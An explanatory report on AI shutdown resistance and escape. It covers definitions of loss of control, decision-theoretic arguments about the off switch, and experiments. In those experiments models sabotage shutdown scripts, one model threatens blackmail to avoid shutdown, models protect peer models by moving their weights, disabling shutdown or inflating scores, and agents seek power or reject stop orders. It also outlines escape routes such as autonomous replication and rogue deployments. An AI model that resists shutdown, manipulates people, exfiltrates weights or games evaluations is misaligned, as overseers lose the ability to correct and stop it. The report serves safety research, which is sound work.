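# When AI Systems Could Resist Shutdown or Escape Control, and Whether Anyone Is Ready

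## What it means for an AI system to resist shutdown or escape control

An AI system is software running on computers, and it stops when the computers stop. But many researchers, companies and governments take seriously the possibility that a future system will prevent its operators from switching it off, or will run somewhere they cannot reach. Researchers use "shutdown resistance" for behaviour that prevents or delays a system's shutdown, and "escape" for a system acting or running outside the computing environment its operator set for it. Whether people could simply unplug such a system depends mostly on where it runs and who controls the machines.

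### Where the system runs

A chatbot's core is a model, which consists largely of weights: a very large file of numbers, fixed during training, that a computer combines with the user's text to calculate a reply. The weights do nothing without chips, electricity and a program to perform the calculation, and a company that runs the chatbot in its own data centre controls all of these. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, told AFP that whoever deployed a system can stop it by denying it computing power (RTL Today, *Debate over potential dangers*, 2026). Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, divides AI systems into three levels of complexity. He considers an emergency shutdown "theoretically and practically possible" for the simplest, a centralised system entirely under its operator's control. "You literally unplug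 a cable" is the plainer version from Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, quoted in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*

A kill switch, meaning any mechanism that can stop an AI system quickly, is therefore ordinary engineering in this setting. The main obstacle to using one is disruption. Papernot expects that as businesses and public institutions build AI into their daily work, cutting the computing power will halt that work too. Cutting the power will also stop only one system. Thierry Poibeau, of the French research centre CNRS, told AFP that no single person controls AI as a whole, so nobody can shut all of it down.

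Stopping a system is harder when it is an AI agent, which uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an agent only if it works with minimal oversight, breaks a broad goal into parts (in practice, makes at least three tool calls on its own), changes things on a computer rather than only conversing, and copes with vague instructions on new tasks. Even if an agent's weights never leave the operator's servers, its actions affect other systems, such as a customer's database, a website or somebody's email account. Unplugging the servers prevents further actions but does not reverse earlier ones, and a program that the agent installed on another machine keeps running. Abbass's two remaining levels are decentralised in this way, with AI programs holding permissions over other software, files or machines. Abbass thinks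 stopping everything would be much more difficult at these levels.

It can also be unclear who is able to shut an AI system down. One company may train the model, another may build the agent around it, and a third may put the agent to work. Staufer and colleagues found documented pause or stop controls for 20 of 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025. Four others ran autonomously with no documented way to stop them, though some of these may have undocumented controls, since the researchers read public documents and did not test the products. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a developer licenses its model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts it and runs it on rented machines. The developer knows the model best but has no operational control over the agent or the hardware, so it cannot switch the agent off if it misbehaves.

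The hardest case is a system with copies on many machines. Anyone who obtains the weights can copy them like any other file and run the copy on suitable hardware, with no connection to the developer. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so, as Colgan and colleagues note, many more places could host a copy than could have trained the original, and these places are smaller and harder to spot. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, stresses that nobody can take back these "open-weight" models once they are released. A hosting site can delete its own copy but not those on private computers. Weights can also spread through theft, or an AI system might obtain computing resources and run copies of itself without human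 help, which researchers call autonomous replication.

Most copies of a model are under somebody's control. A person running a downloaded model on a laptop, for example, can stop it by closing the laptop. The worry is about rogue deployments, in which agents run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Papernot compares them to a computer worm, a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine. Defenders would have to interrupt every copy at once, "device by device by device", because any copy they missed could start the spread again. Colgan and colleagues concede that cutting the power is unlikely to work if a system can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown. Vermeer called a worldwide stop "an almost impossible thing to do", but thought that local measures could be enough for the incidents seen up to September 2026.

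### What counts as losing control

The term "loss of control" has covered both a ten-minute failure to stop a program and a permanent one. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), applies it when human oversight does not adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI and the consequences are unintended and potentially catastrophic. The Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, applies it when one or more such systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. RAND's definition does not depend on whether people can regain control afterwards, whereas that question is central to the Safety Report's.

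The choice of definition can shift the date of the first loss of control by years. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, make this point about the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Read broadly, that has already happened, since models sometimes cheat on tests or ignore instructions. Those cases don't meet the Safety Report's definition, because the people involved easily regained control. Stix and colleagues also noticed that the 2025 edition of the Safety Report, which required that there be "no clear path to regaining control", left unclear whether a case counted as loss of control if recovery was possible but very expensive. The 2026 wording makes clear that it does.

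Stix and colleagues propose sorting the cases into three degrees based on severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. A coding system wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. In another case OpenAI's Operator agent bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.
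- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. In one scenario from the literature, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People eventually pull the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be. The example is human extinction.

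Stix and colleagues drew these degrees from a review of 130 works and found 40 loss of control scenarios. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. Eight of those were bounded and four strict, and none fell below about $1.4 billion, a figure adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events. The researchers infer that deviation is not really loss of control, which seems right for most purposes. The measurements are rougher than the categories, though, because they used the same damage estimate for severity and persistence. Their chart therefore cannot separate a disaster that is over in a day from a smaller one that lasts for years. And since they define the strict degree by its outcome, a system that nobody could stop but that did limited harm does not clearly fit any of the degrees.

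Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, make the more basic complaint that writers on the subject rarely define control before discussing its loss. That is a little unfair to the Safety Report, whose glossary defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including by halting it. Chin and colleagues would instead define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They acknowledge that people have long been losing control in this sense, so their definition is not much help in dating a future loss of control. But they also make the useful observation that control always belongs to a particular person or group. For example, a user can lose control of an agent while the company hosting it could still end the process in seconds.

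Humans may lose control of some AI systems gradually, with no identifiable moment when it happens. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect loss of control, contrasts an older view, in which a system either is or is not under human control, with one in which human influence erodes as people come to depend on AI. Bengio and colleagues call the gradual kind "passive" and distinguish it from "active" loss of control, in which systems themselves undermine oversight. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at Sorbonne University, told AFP that growing dependence is the more concrete danger, and that talk of kill switches can mislead people into fearing a machine with a will of its own. The two kinds are connected, since an institution that cannot work without its AI system will hesitate to switch it off. Questions about shutdown and escape, however, mainly concern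 the active kind.

### Capability, propensity and opportunity

Bengio and colleagues break active loss of control into three conditions, all of which must hold. A system needs the capability to undermine human control, for instance by carrying out long plans or copying itself to new hardware. It needs a propensity to use that capability against its operators' wishes, which might come from a flaw in training or from a person who instructs it to behave that way. It also needs an opportunity, which depends on its surroundings. A customer service chatbot with no access to cloud computing accounts has little chance to copy itself, whatever its skills and tendencies. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) draws a similar division from criminology, where harm results when motive, ability and weak control come together. Its third factor is the system's own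 ability to keep going despite monitoring, which Bengio and colleagues count as a capability.

The three conditions change in different ways. Capability has mostly risen from one generation of models to the next, so forecasters can try to extend the trend. Propensity can rise or fall when a developer changes its training methods. Opportunity depends largely on human decisions, and an administrator can create it in an afternoon by granting an agent broader permissions. Stix and colleagues recommend starting with opportunity, partly because operators can restrict permissions now, while researchers do not agree on which capabilities and propensities would suffice.

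A forecast of "when" may therefore concern any one of the conditions or all of them together. Suppose, with invented figures, that a forecaster gives a 60% chance that some system will be capable enough by 2030, a 30% chance that such a system will also have the propensity, and a 50% chance that a system with both will have the opportunity. The chance of all three is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 9%. A journalist could report either 60% or 9% from the same forecast. Multiplying three separately published estimates isn't safe, because the conditions influence one another. For example, a more capable system may be able to gain access that nobody gave it.

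In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight relevant properties, including strategic deception and autonomous replication, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". This rating describes the strength and direction of the evidence, though it is easy to misread as a low probability. The evidence covered models available up to mid-2025 and came largely from artificial test settings.

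### Four events that forecasts confuse

Even forecasters who have all three conditions in mind may be dating different things. Four events in particular tend to run together.

1. Resistance in a test: a model first prevents or delays its own shutdown in an experiment. The researchers supply the opportunity and keep control of the machine throughout. *SysAdmin* (2026), a paper on measuring power-seeking in AI models, explicitly separates unsanctioned acts in controlled settings from loss of control.
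2. First escape: a system first leaves the environment its operator set for it. It may only act outside, with its weights still on the operator's servers, in which case the operator can still cut it off. If it runs outside, on somebody else's hardware, the operator may not be able to. An escape need not involve any resistance to shutdown, since an agent might leave simply because the shortest route to finishing its task leads out.
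3. Survival: a system first keeps running despite a determined effort to stop it. How much this means depends on who made the effort. Colgan and colleagues describe six escalating responses, from monitoring by the developer to disconnecting a site from the electricity grid, and a system that outlasts the developer's measures might still not outlast a government's.
4. Irreversible loss: nobody, including governments acting together, can stop the system any longer.

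The Safety Report's definition of loss of control covers irreversible loss and the more serious cases of survival, in which regaining control is possible but extremely costly. It excludes resistance in a test and a brief escape. The events need not follow one another closely, or at all. Years might pass between an escape and a system surviving a serious attempt to stop it, and defenders might use that time to make survival harder. So a forecaster who expects an escape within two years may not disagree with one who thinks irreversible loss will never happen.

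## Theoretical arguments about shutdown and what they say about timing

Long before anyone could test a capable AI system, philosophers and computer scientists debated whether one would resist shutdown. The argument is that a system has a reason to resist if it has a goal it cannot reach once it is off, even if it has no survival instinct. Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will show such tendencies unless designers explicitly counteract them. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) gives the example of a chess robot, which has a reason to stay on because it cannot play chess while it is off.

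The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point in 2012 as "instrumental convergence". Some intermediate aims, including self-preservation, help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that this conflates an aim being useful to an agent with the agent pursuing it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, for example, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it. Whether a system resists shutdown therefore depends on what it would lose by resisting as well as what it would gain.

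### When resistance pays

Consider a system that always picks the action that scores best by its goal. It gains from resisting when

chance of shutdown × value lost > cost of resisting + (chance of getting caught × penalty)

"Value lost" means how much less of its goal the system achieves if it stops. Words like "value" and "prefer" are shorthand for how the system ranks outcomes and don't imply feelings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that shutdown has a 10% chance of happening and would lose the system 100 points. The left side is 10. If resisting would lose it 3 points, and people would catch it half the time and impose a 20-point penalty, the right side is 13, so the system does better by not resisting. Now suppose a more capable version loses only 1 point by resisting and gets caught a fifth of the time. The right side falls to 5, so this version does better by resisting, even though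 its goal is the same.

Greater capability changes several of these terms. Resisting takes less effort as a system becomes more skilful. The value lost to a shutdown tends to rise, because a more capable system achieves more in each hour it runs. The chance of getting caught could rise or fall, since people can improve their monitoring while the system gets better at avoiding it. The chance of shutdown depends mostly on people's decisions. Penalties are hard to use as a deterrent, because the main ones available to an operator are shutdown and retraining, and a system that already expects a shutdown has little more to lose.

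The inequality also assumes that resistance works. If it would succeed only one time in ten, the left side shrinks to a tenth. The argument has little force for weak systems mainly because their resistance would rarely succeed. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, note that a simple program is easy to stop at the press of a button. Stopping a system becomes harder when it is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code or manipulating the people who might press the button.

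### Rewarding a system for shutting down

Designers might try to remove a system's incentive to resist shutdown by rewarding it for stopping. Soares and colleagues tested this idea in a model where the system acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the system acts again. The system gets its ordinary score if nobody presses the button and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does.

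The shutdown reward is very hard to set. Suppose that continuing to run is worth 100 points, the shutdown reward is 90, and the programmers press the button half the time. The system expects 95 points. If it misleads the programmers, the chance of a press falls to 20%, but its ordinary score drops by 5 points. It would then expect 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 90 = 94, so honesty is slightly better. If the system becomes a more skilful liar and deception lowers its ordinary score by only 1 point, it expects 97.2 and misleads them. If the reward is too large, the system instead tries to get itself shut down, possibly by doing harm until somebody presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved both results in general form. They also observed that the less manipulation lowers the system's score, the more closely the reward must match the value of continuing to run.

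A technique called utility indifference adjusts the reward automatically so that the system expects the same score whether or not anybody presses the shutdown button. The system then has no incentive to prevent a press, but it also has no incentive to keep the button working. If it writes software to run heavy machinery on a building site, for example, it won't make the machinery obey a shutdown command if doing so takes even slight extra effort.

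A system of this kind also plans as though nobody will press the button, which can give it a reason to cause a press. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it calculates an expected score of 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the only outcome without a press is heads, so it calculates an expected score of 10 and builds the arm. Soares and colleagues wanted a system that shuts down on command, neither prevents nor causes the command, passes this behaviour on to any system it builds, and otherwise does its job. They knew of no design that met all these requirements.

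### Learning without learning to avoid the button

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) addresses the narrower problem of a system that learns by trial and error while people sometimes interrupt it. For example, a warehouse robot gets a larger reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it gets no reward. The robot may learn to stay indoors, although nobody intended the interruptions to teach it anything. A system could learn to disable its off switch in the same way.

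Their solution is to have an interruption temporarily override the robot's choice of action, and to use a learning method that ends up behaving as if no more interruptions will come. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, already works like this. It rates an action by assuming that the best available action will follow, whatever the robot actually does next, so a forced stop does not lower the rating of going outside. The proof for Q-learning requires that interruptions leave the robot enough chances to explore. A related algorithm called Sarsa uses the action that really follows, including a forced one, so interruptions can bias it, but a simple modification removes the bias.

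Orseau and Armstrong also proved that safe interruptibility is possible even for an idealised learner too powerful for any real computer to run. This is a counterexample to the idea that every sufficiently intelligent agent must resist shutdown. However, the proofs cover particular learning methods and assume that the designers have specified the right reward, so they do not show how to make today's models safely interruptible. Newspapers nicknamed the work Google's "big red button". *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls the nickname misleading because installing a kill switch is easy, and the challenge is to train an agent that does not learn to avoid it.

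### Making the system unsure of its goal

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes a system that treats a shutdown as information. Its robot tries to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. The robot can act immediately, bypassing the off switch; switch itself off; or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow the action or switch the robot off.

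Suppose the robot estimates that an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off yields 0. If the robot waits, a well-informed human will allow the action when it is good and press the switch when it is bad, so waiting yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The robot therefore has an incentive to keep the switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

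The robot defers only if it is uncertain about the action and the human has good judgement. The table keeps the same payoffs but varies the robot's confidence that the action is good. The last column gives the human error rate above which the robot stops deferring, assuming the human is equally likely to misjudge good and bad actions.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting immediately | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Human error rate above which waiting is no longer best |
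|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

At 60% confidence, a robot that distrusts the human switches itself off, which is harmless. At 90% and above, it goes ahead without permission. A robot that is certain gains nothing by asking, so even the slightest chance of human error is a reason to bypass the switch. Sometimes that would be right. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. The danger is a system that is confident and wrong, and designers can't avoid this by making the system as unsure as possible, because a very unsure system is not much use.

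*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of belief and human error, but how the system learns what people want poses a deeper problem. Soares and colleagues had already imagined a system told to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and unsure what produces it. Such a system might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist attempts to stop it drugging people, because it has no doubt about the goal itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the robot in their game can learn about the human's wishes only from the switch. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

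### The conflict with usefulness

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved three theorems showing that the difficulty of ensuring shutdown comes from qualities people want in an AI agent. The first concerns an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. If the agent's preferences and planning meet six conditions, it will reliably try to prevent the press when it prefers to keep running and to cause the press when it prefers to stop.

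An agent with no preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed would be safe, but Thornley's second theorem implies that useful agents will usually have one. For example, an agent might discover from zero to five facts in either a short run or a long one, which gives 36 ways to pair a short run with a long run. If the agent can compare any two outcomes and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of equal length, it can be indifferent in at most six of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to interfere with the button. The third theorem implies that a patient agent would make sacrifices to do so. An agent that would give up 50 facts now to get 101 later would also give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from getting the 101.

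One proposed solution to the shutdown problem is to train agents that have no preference between runs of different lengths. As Thorstad describes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Cullen and colleagues have done this with small agents that collect coins on a grid, and the agents did almost as well as possible on the researchers' measures. Thorstad objects that such an agent chooses at random between a short run and a long one, even if it could collect far more coins in the longer one.

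Thorstad objects that the first theorem leaves out the request to shut down. An operator's request to stop is evidence that something is wrong, and a system that cares about what people want should take it into account, much as the robot does in the off-switch game. Thornley doubts that developers could verify such a disposition. A system trained not to block its shutdown button may have learned only to avoid the particular methods its trainers thought of.

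Their disagreement is partly about how bad a failure has to be. Thorstad wants evidence that a system would ignore an emphatic request to shut down even when its actions threaten human extinction, and the theorems don't establish that. But a system could also resist shutdown by ignoring a routine request, which would require much less indifference to human wishes.

### Whether anyone can guarantee containment

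If a system might resist shutdown, its operators could try to contain it. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) argues that nobody can guarantee containment in general. The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every possible program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

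No containment system can block every harmful program while allowing every harmless one to run, because that would require a perfect harm-checker, able to read any program and determine whether running it would harm people. Such a checker could be used to solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For any harmless calculation, someone could write a program that performs the calculation and then, if it ever finishes, does something harmful. This program would harm people only if the calculation finishes, so the checker's verdict would show whether it does.

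This result is weaker than it sounds. People can cut the power or seal a system off completely without predicting what a program would do, although Alfonseca and colleagues point out that complete isolation would forgo the system's benefits. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which considers powerful AI uncontainable, notes that the proof covers only arbitrary programs. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that no test works for every system but argue that engineers can build particular systems with guarantees. For example, engineers can force a language model to stop after a fixed number of steps. If they run the model in a loop as an agent, they must limit the loop too. They can also filter the model's outputs through a program that judges whether each one is acceptable, though defining "acceptable" is the hard part.

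Alfonseca and colleagues reply that a superintelligence would be too general for the methods engineers use to verify restricted programs. That may be true, but they also concede that people run billions of ordinary programs with no formal guarantee of safety. The theorem applies to those programs too. Because it does not depend on how capable AI is, it cannot help predict when a loss of control might happen.

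### Whether language models pursue goals

The main objection to applying these arguments to current AI is that they describe agents that rank outcomes and pick the best. Developers train a language model to predict text and then adjust its behaviour with further training, rather than writing a goal into it, and the result may not have stable goals. Thorstad notes that arguments that a system will pursue whatever is useful to it often assume, without showing, that AI systems are goal-directed agents.

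Even a system with goals may have several, some of which conflict with staying on. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. Thorstad then asked if it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, and the model refused on moral grounds. This is some evidence that language models don't follow instructions literally when the result would be disastrous, but it is weak evidence about shutdown, because a model's answer to a hypothetical question may differ from its behaviour halfway through a task.

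Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to extend the theory to trained systems. They assumed that a system is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. For every such goal that favours shutdown in a new situation, they could construct others that favour carrying on, which makes shutdown unlikely. Thorstad rejects the assumption because language models, like people, apply what they have learned to unfamiliar cases. A person who has learned not to steal does not need to be taught separately not to steal albino snakes. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow examined agents with randomly selected desires and found that rationality biases them towards certain choices, such as those that preserve their desires or leave less to chance. This gives Bostrom's argument some support, but it does not show that any particular system will resist shutdown.

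Defenders of the theory have a good answer to part of this objection. A temporary task is enough to produce resistance, even without a lifelong ambition. A model told to finish a list of problems will leave some unsolved if it stops early, and Thorstad finds it unsurprising that some models in experiments continued past a shutdown warning for this reason. Developers are also trying to build agents that complete long projects, which requires the patience and fine discrimination in Thornley's theorems. The objection is therefore stronger for a chatbot than for an agent trained to overcome obstacles over many hours. Such an agent might even resist out of habit, treating a shutdown command as another obstacle without any calculation about its future. Experiments are needed to determine how far real models behave in these ways.

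### Conditions without a date

To use the inequality to predict a date, a forecaster would need to know how strongly a future system will favour continuing to run, how easily it could resist shutdown and how likely people are to notice. The theorems don't provide any of these values. Several depend on where and how people use the system, so the most capable system may not be the first to resist. A weak agent with broad permissions and little monitoring could have more to gain from resisting than a much stronger one in a closely watched data centre.

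Theory suggests that as resisting shutdown becomes easier for a system, smaller flaws in its goals are enough to make resistance worthwhile. Developers therefore cannot assume that a design that was safe in a weak system will stay safe in a stronger one. A system with an incentive to resist may still fail if it tries. The theory describes conditions under which resistance would make sense for a system, but it does not predict whether or when those conditions will arise.

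## Laboratory tests of whether models resist being shut down

Palisade Research, a US organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, designed the best-known test of shutdown resistance. A model controlling a simulated computer works through a list of maths problems. Partway through, a message warns that asking for the next problem will shut the computer down. The model can allow the shutdown and leave the list unfinished, or sabotage the shutdown and carry on. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported early results from 100 trials per model, in a version that did not tell the models to allow the shutdown. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 trials, OpenAI's codex-mini in 30, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3.

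Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade later extended the experiment to 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. As Thorstad describes, they counted a model as resisting only if it answered more problems after it should have been shut down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of trials. When the user's message told them to comply with a shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task brought its rate to 67%. Telling it that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction" reduced the rate to 2%.

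Palisade also tried placing the instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. Across all the versions that explicitly told models not to interfere with shutdown, the highest rate of interference was 97%, again for Grok 4. Changing a few words of the instruction, or its position, could therefore move the same model from almost always resisting shutdown to almost never resisting it.

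### Self-preservation or a confusing instruction

This sensitivity suggests that the models may have been unsure which of two instructions to follow. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), a reply to Palisade by Senthooran Rajamanoharan, Neel Nanda and their team, tested this idea on Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar environment. Its measure of compliance was stricter than Palisade's. The model was counted as complying only if it immediately asked for the next problem, so it failed if it looked around first or tried to hand in its answers early.

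With no instruction about shutdown, Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. The figure rose to 84% when the instructions warned that a shutdown message might come and that the model must comply. In the runs where it failed to comply, its written reasoning cited a need to finish the task or at least save its progress. Compliance reached 100% after the researchers rewrote the instructions to say that shutdown took priority over everything else and that the way to comply was to keep asking for problems. It stayed at 100% when they added that the model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one, which should be especially likely to provoke any survival drive. The same wording produced full compliance from o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs.

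In another experiment, the shutdown request came only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time, even under the original, unclear instructions. This result is the most informative of the set because it suggests that the earlier resistance was about finishing the task. A system that valued staying on for its own sake would have had just as much reason to resist after submitting its answers.

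Palisade had meanwhile run its own follow-up with clearer instructions, which reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. Google DeepMind tested Palisade's wordings in its own environment and confirmed that they worked less well than DeepMind's, probably partly because they did not explain how to comply. Gemini had sometimes done nothing, treating inaction as the way to accept a shutdown. Palisade retested Gemini 2.5, Grok 4, o3 and GPT-5 in October 2025, according to TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* (2025). Grok 4 and o3 still tried to undermine the shutdown. ARY News' *Palisade Research reveals AI models have their own survival drive* (2025) quotes Palisade as conceding that "we don't have robust explanations" for the behaviour, a more cautious position than the article's headline.

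In February 2026, Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* extended the test to a robot dog controlled by a language model. The model used the robot's camera to patrol a room containing a red button marked as the robot's off switch. When it saw a person press the button, the model sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown. As with the maths problems, an instruction to allow shutdown made this rarer in simulated trials but did not eliminate it.

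The two teams agree on more than the headlines suggest. Google DeepMind accepts that models misread instructions in ways that could cause harm, but classes this as a risk of accidents, not as evidence that models have their own agenda. The model's motive makes little difference to an operator with a runaway agent and a badly worded prompt. A commenter on the post objected that the results with clearer wording show only that today's models give explicit instructions more weight than the reasoning that staying on would help them finish the task. Developers cannot write an exception for every harmful shortcut, and more training on long tasks might strengthen that reasoning. A member of the DeepMind team answered that following the original task instruction was enough to explain everything they had seen. The experiment cannot settle this, because the disagreement is about what stronger models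 will do.

Thorstad adds that a model in Palisade's test did no harm by carrying on, so the results don't show whether it would resist shutdown in order to do harm. An Anthropic experiment came closer to testing this. Claude 4 read fictional emails implying that a supervisor was having an affair and would shut it down at 5 p.m., and it threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Google DeepMind examined such findings in March 2026 and traced them largely to prompts stressing the importance of achieving the goal. The rate of scheming or sabotage fell to almost zero without that language, which businesses rarely include in their prompts.

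### Models that protect other models

Resistance to shutdown is harder to explain by an unfinished task when a model prevents the shutdown of a different model. Potter and colleagues, at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses, tested seven models in 2026, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. According to Kahn, each model worked for a fictional AI company, where it either graded another model's performance or managed the files containing that model's weights. Doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. The prompts included no instruction to prevent this and did not stress the importance of the task.

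All seven models protected the other model at significant rates, by inflating its scores, interfering with its shutdown or moving its weights elsewhere. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown in 99.7% of trials when the documents described a good working relationship with the other model. Gemini 3 Pro moved the other model's weights in up to 97% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly, refusing the task as unethical and asking for an appeals process. Models still protected a model with which they had a hostile history, though less.

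Models also resisted their own shutdown more often when another model was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when it knew of another model, and in 1% otherwise. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* found the same pattern in a separate experiment with four models. When the scenario included another model, GPT-4o's rate of self-preservation rose from 1% to 43%, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 2% to 83%.

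Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley work, told Kahn that the team does not know why this happens. Possible explanations include role-playing, imitation of stories in the training data, and safety training that made the models too broadly averse to harm. Role-playing is hard to rule out because the test was set in a fictional company whose documents describe a friendship between two AI systems. Still, Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently moved another model's weights when the team ran it in the ordinary software that companies use to build agents. This matters in practice because companies have begun to use some models to supervise others, and a supervisor that inflates another model's grades to prevent its shutdown does not work as a safeguard.

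### Power-seeking in ordinary work

Most of these experiments confront the model with a threat of shutdown. *SysAdmin* instead looks for power-seeking during routine work, which it defines as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what a task needs. Seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, each acted as the administrator of a Linux computer. Each model did a sequence of 10 tasks 10 times under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks. The conditions varied whether the model was threatened with termination if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests, and whether it was told that people would review its work for shortcuts.

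An automated judge flagged power-seeking in 51 of the 2,800 tasks, or 1.8%, and human reviewers agreed in 40 of those cases. After correction for the judge's errors, the rates ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers attributed some of Gemini's score to confusion, since it started on tasks that nobody had yet assigned to it. The threat of termination did not raise the average rate. The judge flagged 1% of tasks under the threat alone and 2% with neither a threat nor a notice of review. Power-seeking was more common in harder tasks, with a rate of 8.7% in those that took a model 16 to 20 steps and 1% in those that took five or fewer. To check that the judge could recognise power-seeking, the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro to seek power, and the judge flagged all 40 runs.

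The low totals exclude the behaviour closest to shutdown resistance, which the researchers recorded separately as "resistance to goal modification". During some tasks, they sent a security alert ordering the model to abandon its work, with an authentication code that the model had received at the start. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs, calling the order unverified, and Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of the alerts as attempts to trick it. Claude had some reason to reject the alert, which arrived as a user message because the researchers could not send Claude a system message mid-conversation. Agents at work do encounter forged instructions, and an outsider could easily sabotage an agent that obeyed every order to stop.

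### Newer models and verified requests

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, addressed this problem by giving agents a way to check who had sent a request. Their team includes Thornley, whose theorems set out why useful agents may interfere with a shutdown button. They took recordings of agents at work, inserted a request to stop, and noted whether the model stopped, postponed, refused or asked for a check of the request's digital signature. The recordings came from two standard sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents. They ran 63,000 tests, using 50 tasks or sessions from each source, six wordings of the request, 10 insertion points and seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

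Models failed to comply with 0.8% of requests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The table gives the Terminal-Bench results. Its middle column covers a smaller set of 300 tests per model in which agents could not verify the request. The last column shows how often a model wrongly stopped when the researchers hid a forged request in a file or query result.

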